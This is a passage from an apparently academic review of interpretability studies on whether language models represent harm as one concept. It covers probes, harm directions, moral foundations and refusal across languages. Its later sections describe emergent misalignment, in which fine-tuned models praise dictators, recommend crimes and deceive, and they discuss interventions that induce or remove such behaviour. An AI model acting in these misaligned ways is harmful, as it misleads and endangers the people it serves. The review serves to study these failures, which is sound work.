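If harm has several criteria and a model's internal structure mirrors them, requests for malware, slurs and fake invoices should each have their own direction, and a probe trained on one kind should do poorly on the others. Researchers have tested this by finding a direction for each category in a set of already sorted requests and comparing the directions. Some found nearly the same direction for every category, and others found several distinct ones. Much of the disagreement comes from the harmless text they used for comparison, and some may come from the categories.

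### Fifty-five directions that almost coincide

Shah and colleagues report the most unified representation of harm. Their 55 kinds of harm are the subcategories of CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories. They trained a probe for each subcategory to separate 10 of its questions from the same 10 ordinary instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 55 probe directions had an effective rank of 1 at a threshold of 95% in every layer except the second-to-last. Under the shared-plus-specific model, that rank implies a cosine of about 0.95 between any two subcategories, so the part common to all harms would be more than four times as long as the part specific to each. In Qwen2 7B, the effective rank also fell to 1, but only at lower thresholds.

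Other results from the same experiments fit badly with a single harm direction. The researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%. The 55 new directions were also close to parallel, with an effective rank of 1 at a threshold of 84%. The subcategories therefore share at least two directions at right angles to each other, whereas a single property of harmfulness would need only one. But two collections of text usually differ in several ways, such as length, phrasing and vocabulary, and each difference could give all 55 probes another shared direction.

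The probes also did poorly on outside data. Shah and colleagues combined them into one detector, which classified a prompt as harmful if any probe did, and tested it on 100 school maths problems and 100 harmful requests from another collection. Accuracy averaged 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. The test should have been easy, since maths problems look little like harmful requests. The detector worked better in the middle layers than in the earliest and latest ones, where it classified too many harmful requests as safe, so a badly placed cut-off may explain part of the low accuracy. But the probes also reacted to isolated words. They gave high harm scores to "weapons" in a sentence about a chef's knives and to "confidential" in one about a club's secret recipe.

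The researchers used an algorithm to group the 55 directions by similarity. The groups matched CatQA's 11 categories no better than chance. If the part that the directions share makes up 95% of the total, the remainder could be mostly noise, because ten prompts give only a rough estimate of what distinguishes one kind of harm, such as employment scams.

### The effect of shared safe prompts

In the earlier extreme case, the directions for harms with nothing in common had a cosine of 0.5 because they shared a set of safe prompts. Random error in a small sample of safe prompts can have the same effect, because the same error enters every direction.

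A cosine of 0.95 requires more than that. Let every average activation have length 1. Let r be the cosine between the averages of two harmful subcategories, and q the cosine between either of them and the safe average. The cosine between the two differences is then

1 − (1 − r) / (2(1 − q)).

If r and q are both 0, this gives 0.5. It reaches 0.95 when 1 − r is a tenth of 1 − q, for example when r is 0.98 and q is 0.8. The harmful prompts then have to be much more like one another than like the safe prompts. Harmfulness could make them so, but so could coming from the same dataset. (A trained probe need not follow the difference of means exactly, so the formula is only a guide to what Shah and colleagues measured.)

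*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the effect of the baseline. The experiment used probes on the model OLMo 2 1B for six properties with no moral content, including sentiment, tense and grammaticality. When all six probes shared one set of 40 neutral statements, the average cosine between their directions was 0.53, close to the 0.5 of the extreme case. When each example had its own matched neutral twin, the average was 0.013. The probes with matched twins still classified their own sentences perfectly at their best layer, so the low cosine does not mean they had learned nothing.

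Changing the baseline alone can therefore move a cosine from about 0 to about 0.5. Shah and colleagues did not repeat their measurement with matched prompts, so it is unclear how much of their 0.95 would remain. Their result is weak evidence for a large common core of harm.

### Directions that differ between categories

Zhao and colleagues also used CatQA but found much less agreement. In Qwen2 7B, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harm directions for the other categories. The corresponding refusal direction, which they measured a few tokens later, had an average cosine of 0.89 with the others. In the shared-plus-specific model, these cosines correspond to a shared part about 1.2 times as long as the specific part for harm and 2.8 times as long for refusal. Differences between categories are therefore easier to find in the harm directions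 than in the refusal directions.

Zhao and colleagues seem to compare every category with the same harmless instructions, so some of the 0.6 could come from the baseline too. If so, a shared baseline cannot be the whole reason Shah and colleagues found much more unity. Shah and colleagues trained probes on very small samples, used every token of each prompt, and measured the output of the attention component, which is only one of the things that each layer adds to the activation. Zhao and colleagues subtracted averages of the full activation at one token. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time.

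An experiment in the appendix tested whether the differences affect the model's judgements of harm. The researchers asked Qwen2 whether requests from the hate category could cause harm, and shifted its activations against one category's harm direction while it processed each request. The shift worked if the model answered "No".

| Source of the direction | Share of "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
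| Adult content | 100% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |

The average direction did much worse than the hate direction, so it lacks part of what makes the language model judge hateful requests harmful. If the categories differed only by noise, the average should have worked at least as well as any single direction, because averaging reduces noise. The result for adult content does not fit the shared-plus-specific model either. That model puts all the specific parts at right angles, so the directions for adult content and political campaigning should have been equally effective on hateful requests, and they were not. Some categories apparently share more with each other than with the rest. These figures come from one language model and one test category, with each direction reported at its best layer.

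Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions were further apart in Llama 3 and Qwen2 than in the older Llama 2, and suggest that more capable models distinguish more finely between harms. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially since their developers trained them differently.

In an exploratory research post, Maruyama and Pace followed the directions through the training of a single model, OLMo 3 7B. They took 39 snapshots, from the untrained network to the finished assistant, and computed directions for seven categories with about 1,000 training prompts each. The directions never merged, even though all the categories shared one harmless baseline. Violence and non-violent crime stayed fairly close to the general harm direction, discrimination was further away, hate speech was further still, and privacy violations were the furthest. This order appeared within about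 the first thousand training steps and then changed little. The main exception was that training the model to follow instructions initially moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general direction.

Traces of the order were already visible in the untrained network, which had not yet learned anything about privacy or violence. At that stage, the differences must have come from the words and format of the prompts, so the persistence of the order may not be evidence for lasting differences between harms.

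### What remains after removing general harm

Matched prompts can reduce these problems. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic and in similar words. For example, a request to copy a coworker's private files from a shared computer is paired with a request to back up one's own files from it. Subtracting the model's representation of one prompt from its representation of the other removes much of what they share, such as computers and files, and leaves what distinguishes taking a coworker's private files from backing up one's own.

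The researchers built 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories, and another 100 drawn about evenly from all of them. They kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. For each layer, they computed a category's harm direction v_c from that category's pairs and the general harm direction v_g from the pooled pairs. If u is v_g rescaled to length 1, the category residual is

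v_c − (v_c·u)u.

Suppose the general direction is (2, 0) and the privacy direction is (3, 2). Then u is (1, 0), and the part of the privacy direction along u is (3, 0). The residual is (0, 2), which is at right angles to the general direction by construction.

A residual might represent only a topic, such as privacy, or it might also represent harmfulness that the general direction misses. To test this, the researchers gave three models harmless instructions, added one residual to the activations, and asked whether the instruction could cause harm. If the residual represented only the topic, the models should have kept answering "No".

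The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models on whether they judged instructions harmful. In Qwen2.5 7B, the hate residual raised the share of harmless instructions that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points for illegal activity. The residuals for child abuse, physical harm and privacy violations also had small effects, and those for the other five categories had little or none. The categories ranked similarly in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.97 between Gemma 2 and Llama 3, 0.92 between Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and 0.89 between Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

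These results show that one general direction does not capture everything the models represent as harmful. They do not show how much it misses, because the researchers rescaled every residual to the length of the general direction before adding it, so a residual that made up a small part of its category's direction was added as strongly as one that made up most of it.

The mix of categories in the pool also affects which residuals carry harm. Suppose that nine of the 11 categories share a direction, A, and the other two share a direction, B, of equal length and at right angles to A. The pooled direction is then proportional to 9A + 2B. Removing it leaves about 95% of the squared length of B but only about 5% of that of A. The B residuals would carry a lot of harmfulness simply because those categories were outnumbered. Hate and adult content could be such a pair, since Zhao and colleagues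 found that the direction for one worked perfectly on the other. Both categories include text that many people find offensive in itself, whereas requests about malware or fraud are mainly a problem because of what the user might do next. If so, the models would represent roughly two broad kinds of harm rather than 11. The high correlations between models are compatible with this reading, because all three models faced the same mix of categories.

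### Where the categories come together

Adding a residual in one layer usually moved the activations in later layers towards the general harm direction, even though the residual was at right angles to that direction in the layer where it was added. Most residuals had a larger effect than random directions that were also at right angles to general harm. The later layers therefore convert category-specific signals into a general one. Such a model's representation of harm would seem fragmented when measured in early layers and more unified when measured in later ones.

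Mohammad and Bayazıt saw a general harm signal build up in a similar way. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts had almost no component along the pooled harm direction until about layer 8. That component then rose steadily through the middle layers, and the cosine with the harm direction reached about 0.4 or more in the late layers. Harmless prompts stayed near zero on average. The pattern held in three other model families and for varied categories of harm.

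Even within one category of harm, the measured direction depends on the layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) examines how four models with up to four billion parameters represent social media posts about self-harm. Directions from neighbouring layers had average cosines between 0.76 and 0.92, but directions from the first and last thirds of a network averaged only 0.14 to 0.38. Directions for self-harm from an early and a late layer can thus differ more than the directions for hate and other harms do in Zhao and colleagues' measurements, but this difference is not evidence that the model applies two norms of self-harm.

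Detecting a single category can also require more than one direction in the same layer. On one of the two datasets, a full probe on Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.97. But along the difference of means, posts about self-harm and other posts were 1.18 standard deviations apart, or an AUROC of about 0.80 if the scores are normally distributed. In the two Llama models, with the same posts and labels, the gap was about 2.1 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.93. Gemma seems to spread the signal over many dimensions.

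Evidence for a common core also comes from models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model produce harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. They needed only about five to ten weights in every million. Disabling the weights found using one category of harm, such as malware, also greatly reduced harmful answers in others, such as hate speech. The sets of weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while the overlap between a harmful category and trivia questions was close to zero.

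This is stronger evidence than a high cosine, because the categories affected one another when the researchers changed the model. But it concerns how models write harmful text. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, so recognition must depend at least partly on other weights. The separation from ordinary abilities was also much clearer after safety training than before it. That training may therefore have created some of the common core by teaching models to treat many different requests alike.

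### Alarming words

A harm probe may detect frightening vocabulary. Maruyama and Pace found that their directions already had AUROCs above about 0.9 in the untrained network. It has no concept of harm, but its activations depend on the words in the prompt, and "steal" is more common in a list of crimes than in a list of household questions. When a language model paraphrased the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. They rose again with further training, so the finished model had learned something that did not depend on particular words.

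For comparison, the researchers tested a truth direction on statements about cities. It started much lower and improved gradually. They doubt that this reflects a difference between truth and harm itself. True and false statements about cities use nearly the same words, so an untrained network has little basis for telling them apart, whereas the harmful and harmless prompts came from separate collections.

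Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tried to separate harm from vocabulary with prompts that use alarming words in harmless and harmful senses. For example, a request for how to kill a Python process (a computer program) is paired with a request for how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data. In four model families, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text. This is good evidence that the activations contain more information than a list of dangerous words.

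The advantage was smaller on another set of prompts, between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests in that set that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. This could make a harm signal look more unified than it is, because requests in different categories can share a menacing tone, or less unified, because hacking, drugs and sex have separate vocabularies.

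In Tsatsos's main experiment, the harm direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82) when developers trained a base model further. Yet a probe from the base model worked about as well on the later versions, with changes in AUROC between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main set of prompts. As with truth, we can't infer much about accuracy from the angle between two directions unless we also know how the activations vary.

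Matched pairs reduce the problem of vocabulary but do not remove it. The study of residuals pairs a request about growing illegal cannabis with one about growing tomatoes, which removes the drug as well as the crime. It also pairs a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, which removes the sexual content as well as whatever makes it harmful. For adult content, it is hard to imagine a pair that changes one without the other, because the sexual content is the reason for the label. The large residual for adult content may therefore partly reflect topic, although topic alone was enough to make models call harmless instructions harmful.

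### What the categories have in common

CatQA's 11 categories do not divide harm by any one principle:

| What defines the category | Categories |
|---|---|
| The kind of loss | Physical harm; economic harm |
| The victim | Child abuse |
| The method | Malware and viruses; fraud and deception |
| The law | Illegal activity |
| A right | Privacy violation |
| The content of the text | Adult content; hate, harassment and violence |
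| A service that a developer may choose to restrict | Political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

The last two categories, "tailored financial advice" and "political campaigning", are especially odd as kinds of harm. The first includes retirement planning and debt management, and the second includes lobbying and activism. These are legal and usually harmless. A company might restrict them in its usage policy to avoid liability or to stay neutral in elections, but they are not kinds of physical or financial injury. If their directions differ from the direction for violence, the model may be correctly representing them as different things. The weak effect of the political campaigning direction on hateful requests is therefore poor evidence that harm itself is fragmented.

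The same two categories are a problem for the claim that harm is unified. Five of the 55 subcategories in Shah and colleagues' experiment were kinds of financial advice. If all 55 directions were equally long and these five were at right angles to the rest, the five would account for 9% of the total squared length, and no single component could account for 95%. So tax planning and retirement planning must lie close to the same line as weapons and racial hate. CatQA's questions about tax planning may be mostly about cheating. If they aren't, the common direction must separate CatQA from ordinary instructions rather than harm from harmlessness.

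The study of residuals kept a pair of prompts only if the model refused the one labelled harmful, which would have removed most ordinary financial questions. One example prompt from the financial category asks for a plan to put all of one's savings into a single speculative stock for "a sure win". Following such a plan could ruin someone, so the prompts in that study may be more harmful than the category's name suggests.

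Weak residuals are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The residuals for financial advice, political campaigning, malware, fraud and economic harm all had little effect on the models' judgements of harm. This may be because the general direction already captures everything harmful about a category, as it might for malware, or because the requests contain little harm in the first place, as they might for financial advice. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to report how far each category's prompts lie along the general direction.

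Other features of the list make harm look more unified. Weapons appear under both illegal activity and physical harm, and scams appear under both economic harm and fraud. Data theft is listed under privacy and identity theft under fraud, although data theft often leads to identity theft. Directions for overlapping categories will be similar whatever the model has learned. The list could therefore bias the results toward either unity or fragmentation, so it would be wrong to discount only the evidence for fragmentation.

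Models may have learned some of these restrictions. After Orgad and colleagues disabled the weights behind harmful answers, the models refused more harmless questions about finance. The researchers think this happened because finance lies close to topics that models learn to refuse. If they are right, a developer's policy can connect retirement planning with weapons inside a model even though no definition of harm does.

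Step 2 of the argument is about the norms that requests violate, but none of these lists sorts requests by norm. Fraud and burglary both violate property rights but fall into different categories, and a single category such as illegal activity can cover many norms. A direct test would group requests by norm, vary the topics within each group, and check whether the directions matched the norms or the topics.

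### Moral foundations in activations

Studies based on Moral Foundations Theory come closer to such a test, because the foundations are supposed to be separate moral concerns. Reblitz-Richardson used 40 pairs of sentences for each of the five original foundations and for liberty, which was added later. Each pair matched a sentence about a moral violation or virtue with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. In the middle and late layers of OLMo 2 1B, the directions for the six foundations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26 with one another.

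Set beside the other measurements, this figure indicates a modest common part:

| Directions | Harmless or neutral text | Average cosine | Shared part ÷ specific part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 subcategories of harm (Shah and colleagues) | Shared | About 0.95 | 4.4 |
| Hate and other categories of harm (Zhao and colleagues) | Apparently shared | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Six unrelated properties (Reblitz-Richardson) | Shared | 0.53 | 1.1 |
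| Six moral foundations (Reblitz-Richardson) | Matched | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| Six unrelated properties (Reblitz-Richardson) | Matched | 0.013 | 0.1 |

The last column uses the shared-plus-specific model, and the 0.95 is inferred from the effective rank. The rows also differ in models and methods, and the method alone can have a large effect. In the first layer of OLMo 2 1B, the cosines between foundations averaged 0.22 with trained probes and 0.41 with differences of means, though both methods used the same sentences.

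Comparing the last two rows is the most informative because the model, method and number of examples were the same. Moral foundations share something that unrelated properties do not. It might be moral wrongness, harm or simply emotion, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also more upsetting than the neutral sentences paired with them. Reblitz-Richardson names emotion as the main possibility left to rule out.

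At the layer for which Reblitz-Richardson gives all the cosines, the care/harm direction had the lowest average cosine with the other directions, 0.23, while loyalty and authority had the highest, 0.29. If all moral judgement rested on harm, as dyadic morality holds, one might expect care/harm to lie closest to the others. The result is only slight evidence against a common template of harm, because the gap is small and the care/harm direction was also the least stable when the researcher resampled the sentences, and instability tends to lower cosines.

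The directions did not form the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity) in the other. Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence for the theory, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a match would occur by chance one time in ten. Care and sanctity fell into the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern the protection of something vulnerable, which resembles Womick and colleagues' account of why people moralise sacred things.

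The common part developed early in training. The average cosine was 0.06 in the untrained network, rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps and slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model seems to have first learned a rough signal for moral content and later separated the foundations slightly more.

Real requests can also violate two norms at once. Reblitz-Richardson used a language model to help write dilemmas for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. If the model simply combined the two foundations, the direction for such dilemmas would lie in the plane defined by the two foundations' directions. On average, only 12% of its squared length lay in that plane, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Most of the rest may come from style, since the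 dilemmas were longer and more narrative than the single sentences. But the result gives little support to the idea that a model evaluates a request by adding up separate scores for each norm.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, reach a more pluralist conclusion. They studied seven models before and after post-training, using about 200 scenarios for each of the five original moral foundations, and tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. All five foundations were separable in all seven models even before post-training. The median gap between posts about a foundation and a baseline of breaches of social convention ranged from 0.24 standard deviations for loyalty to 0.39 for authority. The largest gap in any one model was 0.71, for sanctity in Qwen2.5 7B.

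Yu and colleagues regard this as support for separate moral foundations over a single dimension of harm. But the gaps are modest. If the scores are bell-shaped, 0.39 and 0.24 correspond to AUROCs of only about 0.61 and 0.57. More importantly, foundations can be distinguishable and still have something in common. A direction that contrasts one foundation with the other four removes whatever all five share, so it cannot reveal a common core. Yu and colleagues also used directions that contrast each foundation with breaches of convention. These directions keep what moral violations share, but using the same contrast for each can add a further common component.

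Post-training made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but it made all five moral foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. The foundations themselves were the same throughout, so how distinctly a model represents them depends partly on the developer's training methods.

The models also represented parts of a single moral foundation separately. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many narrower features, and had another language model describe what activated each feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features closest to care fell into separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. A single norm against making people suffer covers both, so a model can represent harms separately even when they fall under the same norm.

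## Whether models respond to harm as one thing

A model could represent physical suffering and emotional distress separately and still respond to both in the same way. At first sight, models seem to treat harm as one thing. Models that refuse to help with one kind of harm usually refuse to help with others, and training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many other ways.

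### Refusals that rise and fall together

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) 315 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, each in ten languages. The prompts covered 18 categories, including theft, weapons, hate speech and self-harm. They ran most models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language. Another model judged whether each of the 1.9 million responses was safe.

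The researchers then applied factor analysis, a way to explain many correlated scores with a few hidden quantities, called factors. If students who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry and history, a single factor, such as general ability, can account for much of the variation in their marks. A second factor accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much variation it accounts for. Here the models are the students and the prompts are the exam questions. The first eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 that the researchers required to treat safety as one dimension. They concluded that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism.

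On a second collection of prompts the ratio was only 3.3, which they call borderline. They also acknowledge that models may have gaps for particular kinds of harm. Even on the first collection, after they adjusted for each configuration's overall safety, responses to prompts correlated slightly more within a category (0.027 on average) than between categories (0.004). The configurations also differed in which categories they handled worst, and agreement between their rankings was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

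A single factor is weak evidence for a single mechanism, because factor analysis compares models with one another and so detects anything that makes some models safer than others. Suppose three developers each build entirely separate detectors for malware, hate speech and fraud. The most thorough developer's model refuses 99% of requests in every category, and the other two refuse 95% and 80%. Refusal rates in the three categories then correlate perfectly, and a single factor, the developer's thoroughness, explains all the variation, even though no model has a shared mechanism. Real models also differ a great deal in overall safety. Claude configurations gave unsafe responses 2% to 4% of the time, and Grok configurations 5% to 28%. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, and each model behaves much the same at different settings, so there are fewer than 61 independent cases.

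A model could refuse different kinds of harmful requests through one mechanism without having a single concept of harm, since developers train models to give much the same reply to requests for malware, slurs and private addresses. The judge in this experiment counted unqualified legal and financial advice as unsafe along with violence and theft, so a model could score well just by following a developer's list of what is unsafe.

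Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. They also cite later work that found secondary directions, so refusal may have several dimensions. Either way, refusal directions for different categories of harm are more alike than the harm directions are, so different judgements of harm may lead to the same refusal.

### Misconduct that spreads

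Refusals are alike partly because developers train them to be. Emergent misalignment is harder to explain this way. It occurs when a model learns one narrow kind of bad conduct from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset, and then behaves badly in unrelated situations, which nobody taught it to do.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

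Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how evenly the misconduct spreads. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested for eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of one kind of misconduct before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

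so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average shift was positive for all eight kinds, but it ranged from 0.04 for help with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to 0.43 for deception. Fine-tuning on good answers, mostly to the same questions, produced an average shift of −0.02, so the bad answers caused the effect.

Most researchers summarise a fine-tuned model by its rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions. This rate explained about 60% of the variation in the eight-part profiles. Two fine-tuned models with identical rates still typically differed by 0.28 on at least one kind of misconduct, four times what resampling the test questions would produce. Misconduct therefore has a large component shared across kinds, along with large differences specific to each kind.

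The common part may not be harm. Made-up facts and flattery increased along with abuse and dangerous advice, and a made-up fact may harm nobody. However, several of the datasets consisted of false answers, which could be why made-up facts increased.

### Shared directions and shared components

If a single representation causes the spread, models fine-tuned on different data should change in similar ways. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount that researchers computed the direction from aligned to misaligned answers for each fine-tuned model and reported in 2025 that these directions were similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied training data.

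| Base model | Two sets of training data | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice; risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice; unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice; the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice; unpopular tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

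Answers that express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, harm nobody. Yet the direction for bad medical advice was closer to the direction for these answers than to the direction for the same advice written as code. If these directions represented harm, we would expect the opposite, so format seems to matter more than harmfulness.

Low cosines can be misleading, as the work on truth showed, but an intervention gave a similar result. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical-advice direction instead lowered it to 1.3%. Other superficial features of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once.

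Two models can also have similar directions but compute them differently. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, therefore compared attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations in the misaligned direction. Of 368 heads, three were among the five with the largest effect for all three fine-tuned models.

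To test whether the heads affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five with those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 39% | 23% | 34% |
| Financial advice | 51% | 13% | 55% |
| Sports advice | 42% | 11% | 43% |

They also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tuned models and measured how strongly each model preferred fixed misaligned answers to aligned ones. On average, outputs from another model had 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own. The shared heads therefore have similar causal effects in the three models and are partly interchangeable.

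These tests used one base model and nine prompts, and the fixed answers all came from the model trained on medical advice. All three datasets also consist of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues found the most agreement, so a model trained on insecure code would be a harder test.

### Harm or a bad character

There are at least two possible explanations for what these models have in common. They may share a general representation of harm, so that learning to cause one kind of harm makes a model more likely to cause others. Alternatively, the training may change the kind of speaker the model imitates. Language models learn from text by and about many kinds of people, and a programmer who knowingly gives a customer insecure code is probably unscrupulous in other ways.

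A bad character can commit fraud, insult strangers and read their letters, even though these acts violate unrelated norms. So if the models share a bad character, emergent misalignment is little evidence that harm is one thing.

Nadaf looked for such a character in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in activations came from the descriptions. For each of medicine, finance, sports and code, Nadaf summarised the differences with four directions. The four sets of directions had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 is complete overlap and random sets would score below 0.001. Removing the shared directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had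 almost no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45% of its answers misaligned.

This is good evidence that a structure already present in the model causes misconduct learned on one subject to spread to others. But a reckless adviser differs from a cautious one mainly in its willingness to risk harm, so the structure could represent danger rather than character. Removing the structure also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have blocked bad answers of every kind.

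Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found more specific signs of a character. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to the assistant's identity. Strengthening individual features in aligned models made as many as 62% of their answers misaligned. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they found stories about villains and domination. The sarcasm features favour the character reading, because sarcasm is a way of speaking rather than a kind of harm. But villains do harm, so a search for text about harm might find many of the same stories.

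Researchers can also vary the training data. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training on answers from an "evil" character with training on merely incorrect advice. With the earlier experiments, this gives five cases:

| Training answers | Harmful? | Bad character? | Misconduct elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code with no explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
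| Insecure code for a security course | No | No | Much less |
| Malicious advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incorrect advice | Often | Unclear | Results differ |
| Unpopular tastes | No | Unclear | Yes |

Both readings predict less misconduct after training on the security course version, so that version does not favour the character reading. The code is the same and the apparent intention changes, but the course also makes the code harmless, just as the request about injuries becomes harmless when the user trains forensic doctors. The contrast also did not appear in Nadaf's own fine-tuned models, where 4.5% to 8.0% of answers were misaligned after training on the course version and 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the unexplained version.

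Incorrect advice could distinguish between the readings, since it can do harm without malice. Su and colleagues found that it led to almost no misalignment, but they counted answers as misaligned only if they showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Domingues and colleagues found that incorrect financial advice led to misaligned answers 18% of the time on the original eight questions.

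The unpopular tastes are the clearest problem for the harm reading, because the data contain no harm to generalise from. They are also a problem for the character reading, because liking bad music isn't wicked. The model may have learned to imitate a contrary person, but if any odd preference can be a sign of bad character, almost no result could count against the character reading. A better experiment would compare a sincere adviser whose advice is dangerous with a malicious one whose schemes never hurt anyone.

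If the models share a character, it is not a consistent one. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six datasets and asked each model whether it resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers. A dishonest character might also claim to be good, so this does not refute the character reading. But preliminary measurements found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles within every model, which suggests that harmful behaviour can spread without a matching change in self-assessment.

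Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. They found that fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and judged evil. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict how aligned a model's answers would be. When Li and colleagues told models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models. Fine-tuning therefore seems to change some habits more than others, though people with bad characters also behave worse in some situations than in others.

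On balance, the character reading has better support than the harm reading, as long as "character" includes tone and role as well as malice. Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence for a common core of harm.

### The same requests in other languages

According to step 2 of the argument, there are several norms of harm, and they vary with culture. Models learn from text in many languages, so they might learn different norms from each and judge the same request differently in Hindi than in German.

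In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied three models in eight languages, using 7,745 English questions about hazardous or unethical uses of technology and their translations. They used sparse autoencoders to find, for each language, the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the language. They measured the cosine similarity between each harm feature and the nearest language feature. In the last third of the layers, it averaged 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 in Qwen2.5 7B, but only about 0.1 in Gemma 2 9B.

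This entanglement affected which language some models answered in. Switching off the harm features for Hindi made harmful answers rarer in all three models. Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma's answers stayed in Hindi. In another experiment, the researchers replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones and switched off the Vietnamese features for harmless answers. The share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama.

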